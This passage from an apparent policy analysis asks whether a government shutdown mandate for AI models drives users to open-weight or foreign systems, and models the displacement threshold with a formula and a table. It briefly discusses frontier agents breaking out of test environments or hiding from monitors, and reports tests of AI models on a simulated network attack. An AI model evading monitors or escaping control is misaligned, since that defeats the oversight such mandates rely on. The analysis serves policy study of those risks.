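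European businesses had more reason than most to leave, because the order singled out foreigners. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*, written while the models were offline, found little sign that they were leaving. The analysts it interviewed said that most firms still chose suppliers on performance and value for money, and that American companies usually offered the best combination. That June, the German software company SAP wrote that fully local infrastructure might be "neither feasible nor desirable".

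Several large firms were spreading their risk instead. Siemens said it used DeepSeek and Qwen along with American and European models, and Renault also used suppliers from China, America and Europe. Both firms may have adopted their Chinese models for reasons other than the order. According to Zach Meyers of the Centre on Regulation in Europe, companies with valuable trade secrets and those in regulated sectors such as finance and energy take independence more seriously. If so, the few organisations that do move may be among those where a failure would matter most.

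The evidence from Europe consists mainly of interviews and company statements, and the article appeared too early to cover the longer-term response, since large companies can take a year or more to replace a supplier. But the evidence shows a gap between what European officials said about the order and what businesses there were willing to pay to avoid another one.

### Bans on other services

Bans and restrictions elsewhere on the internet have displaced users much faster. Italy's data-protection authority led OpenAI to block ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks in spring 2023. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italian programmers' output fell by around half in the first two working days of the block and then recovered. They also found a significant increase in the use of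 tools to bypass blocks, based on Google searches and data on Tor, a network that hides a user's location.

Those Italians were mostly trying to get back to the same product, and they could do so with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. A VPN would not help against an order that stopped a model worldwide, so the Italian case is a better guide to an order that blocks users by location, which many people could evade within a few hours.

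American age-verification laws provide a closer parallel, because some pornography sites complied and others did not. David Lang and colleagues compared Google searches in states with these laws with searches in a weighted combination of other states, which estimates what would have happened without the laws. Three months after the laws took effect, searches for the largest site that complied had fallen by about half. Searches for the largest site that did not comply had risen by about half, and searches for VPNs by about a quarter.

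This is good evidence that a rule can send people to services that ignore it, although it measures searches rather than visits. An AI kill switch would probably drive away fewer users than age checks do. Age checks inconvenience every visitor immediately, and visitors can easily switch to another free site. A kill switch doesn't affect users until officials use it, and a company that wants to change systems may have to rewrite and retest its software. The closest AI equivalent to age checks would be a rule requiring every user of a powerful model to prove their identity or nationality.

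Banning the alternatives could also push developers to channels that are harder to monitor. eWeek warns that a crackdown on Chinese models might do this, but it offers no measurements. An American host now knows which of its customers use GLM or Qwen. If the US government prohibited hosting these models, some of those customers would buy an American model instead, and others would download the weights and run the models themselves.

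### How much displacement would cancel the benefit

To find the limit, let the total harm from covered AI be 1 without a mandate. Suppose the mandate cuts the harm from each unit of covered use by a fraction *c*. It also causes a share *s* of that use to move to systems the law does not reach, where each unit is *k* times as harmful as it was before. The total harm is now

(1 − *s*)(1 − *c*) + *sk*.

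The mandate helps as long as this is less than 1. Rearranging gives

*s* < *c* / (*k* − 1 + *c*).

If the mandate cuts harm by 20 per cent and the alternatives are twice as harmful, the mandate does more good than harm if less than 0.2 / 1.2, or about 17 per cent, of use moves to them. The table shows this limit for other values.

| Reduction in harm from covered use | Alternatives 1.2 times as harmful | Twice as harmful | Five times as harmful |
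|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| 20% | 50% | 17% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 71% | 33% | 11% |

The share in the formula includes only use that moves because of the mandate. It excludes a startup that chose DeepSeek to save money and a customer who switched from Claude to ChatGPT, since the law covers both systems. It therefore also excludes most of the growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter.

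The June figures can still provide a pessimistic estimate, which assumes that the order caused all of Anthropic's lost share on OpenRouter and that all of that use went to systems outside the law. Anthropic lost about 8 per cent of the use it would otherwise have had, measured against the week before Fable 5's release, or about 15 per cent measured against its peak. Both losses are below the limit of 17 per cent. But if the mandate reduced harm by only 5 per cent, the limit would be 4.8 per cent, and either loss would make the law counterproductive.

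The result therefore depends as much on how well the mandate works, which nobody has measured, as on how many people leave. A permanent law might lead more people to switch than the 18-day suspension did, because they would have longer to find an alternative. It might lead fewer to switch if officials never used it.

The relative danger of the alternatives, *k*, depends on the kind of harm. For loss of control, it may be below 1. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones, so they are probably less able to break out of a test environment or hide from a monitor. If a company replaces a frontier agent with a weaker one that can't do these things, the danger may fall even though nobody can stop the new agent remotely. When *k* is 1 or less, the mandate reduces the risk unless every user leaves.

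This advantage could disappear. A company running its own model may lack the monitoring that a large provider does, and may not notice that an agent is misbehaving. As open-weight models become more capable, the lack of monitoring and of a remote switch will matter more, and *k* could rise above 1.

For deliberate misuse, *k* is more likely to be above 1 already, because a user can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and no provider can close the user's account. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July tests by British and American government institutes, Kimi K3 completed the simulated 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times in ten. But the testers had disabled the closed models' outer safeguards to measure the models' capabilities. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

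Suppose a hosted model would succeed in 65 per cent of attacks without safeguards, and its provider blocks 95 per cent of attempts. An attacker using it then succeeds about 3 per cent of the time. An attacker using Kimi K3, which blocks nothing in this example, succeeds 10 per cent of the time, so *k* is about 3. If the provider blocked only 80 per cent of attempts, attacks using the hosted model would succeed 13 per cent of the time and *k* would be about 0.8. The blocking rates are invented, but the example shows that a weaker model can be more dangerous than a stronger one with good safeguards.

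A single average can also hide the users who matter most. Imagine that 1 per cent of use accounts for half of all the harm, and that a mandate drives half of this dangerous use to systems twice as harmful while everyone else stays. Only 0.5 per cent of use has moved, far below the 17 per cent limit. Yet if the mandate cuts harm by 20 per cent for everyone who stays, total harm becomes

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.1,

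an increase of 10 per cent. Token counts and payment records would show almost nothing.

That example probably overstates the effect of a shutdown law, because criminals already have good reasons to avoid hosted models. The law could add to the harm only by driving away criminals who had tolerated all of the provider's other controls.
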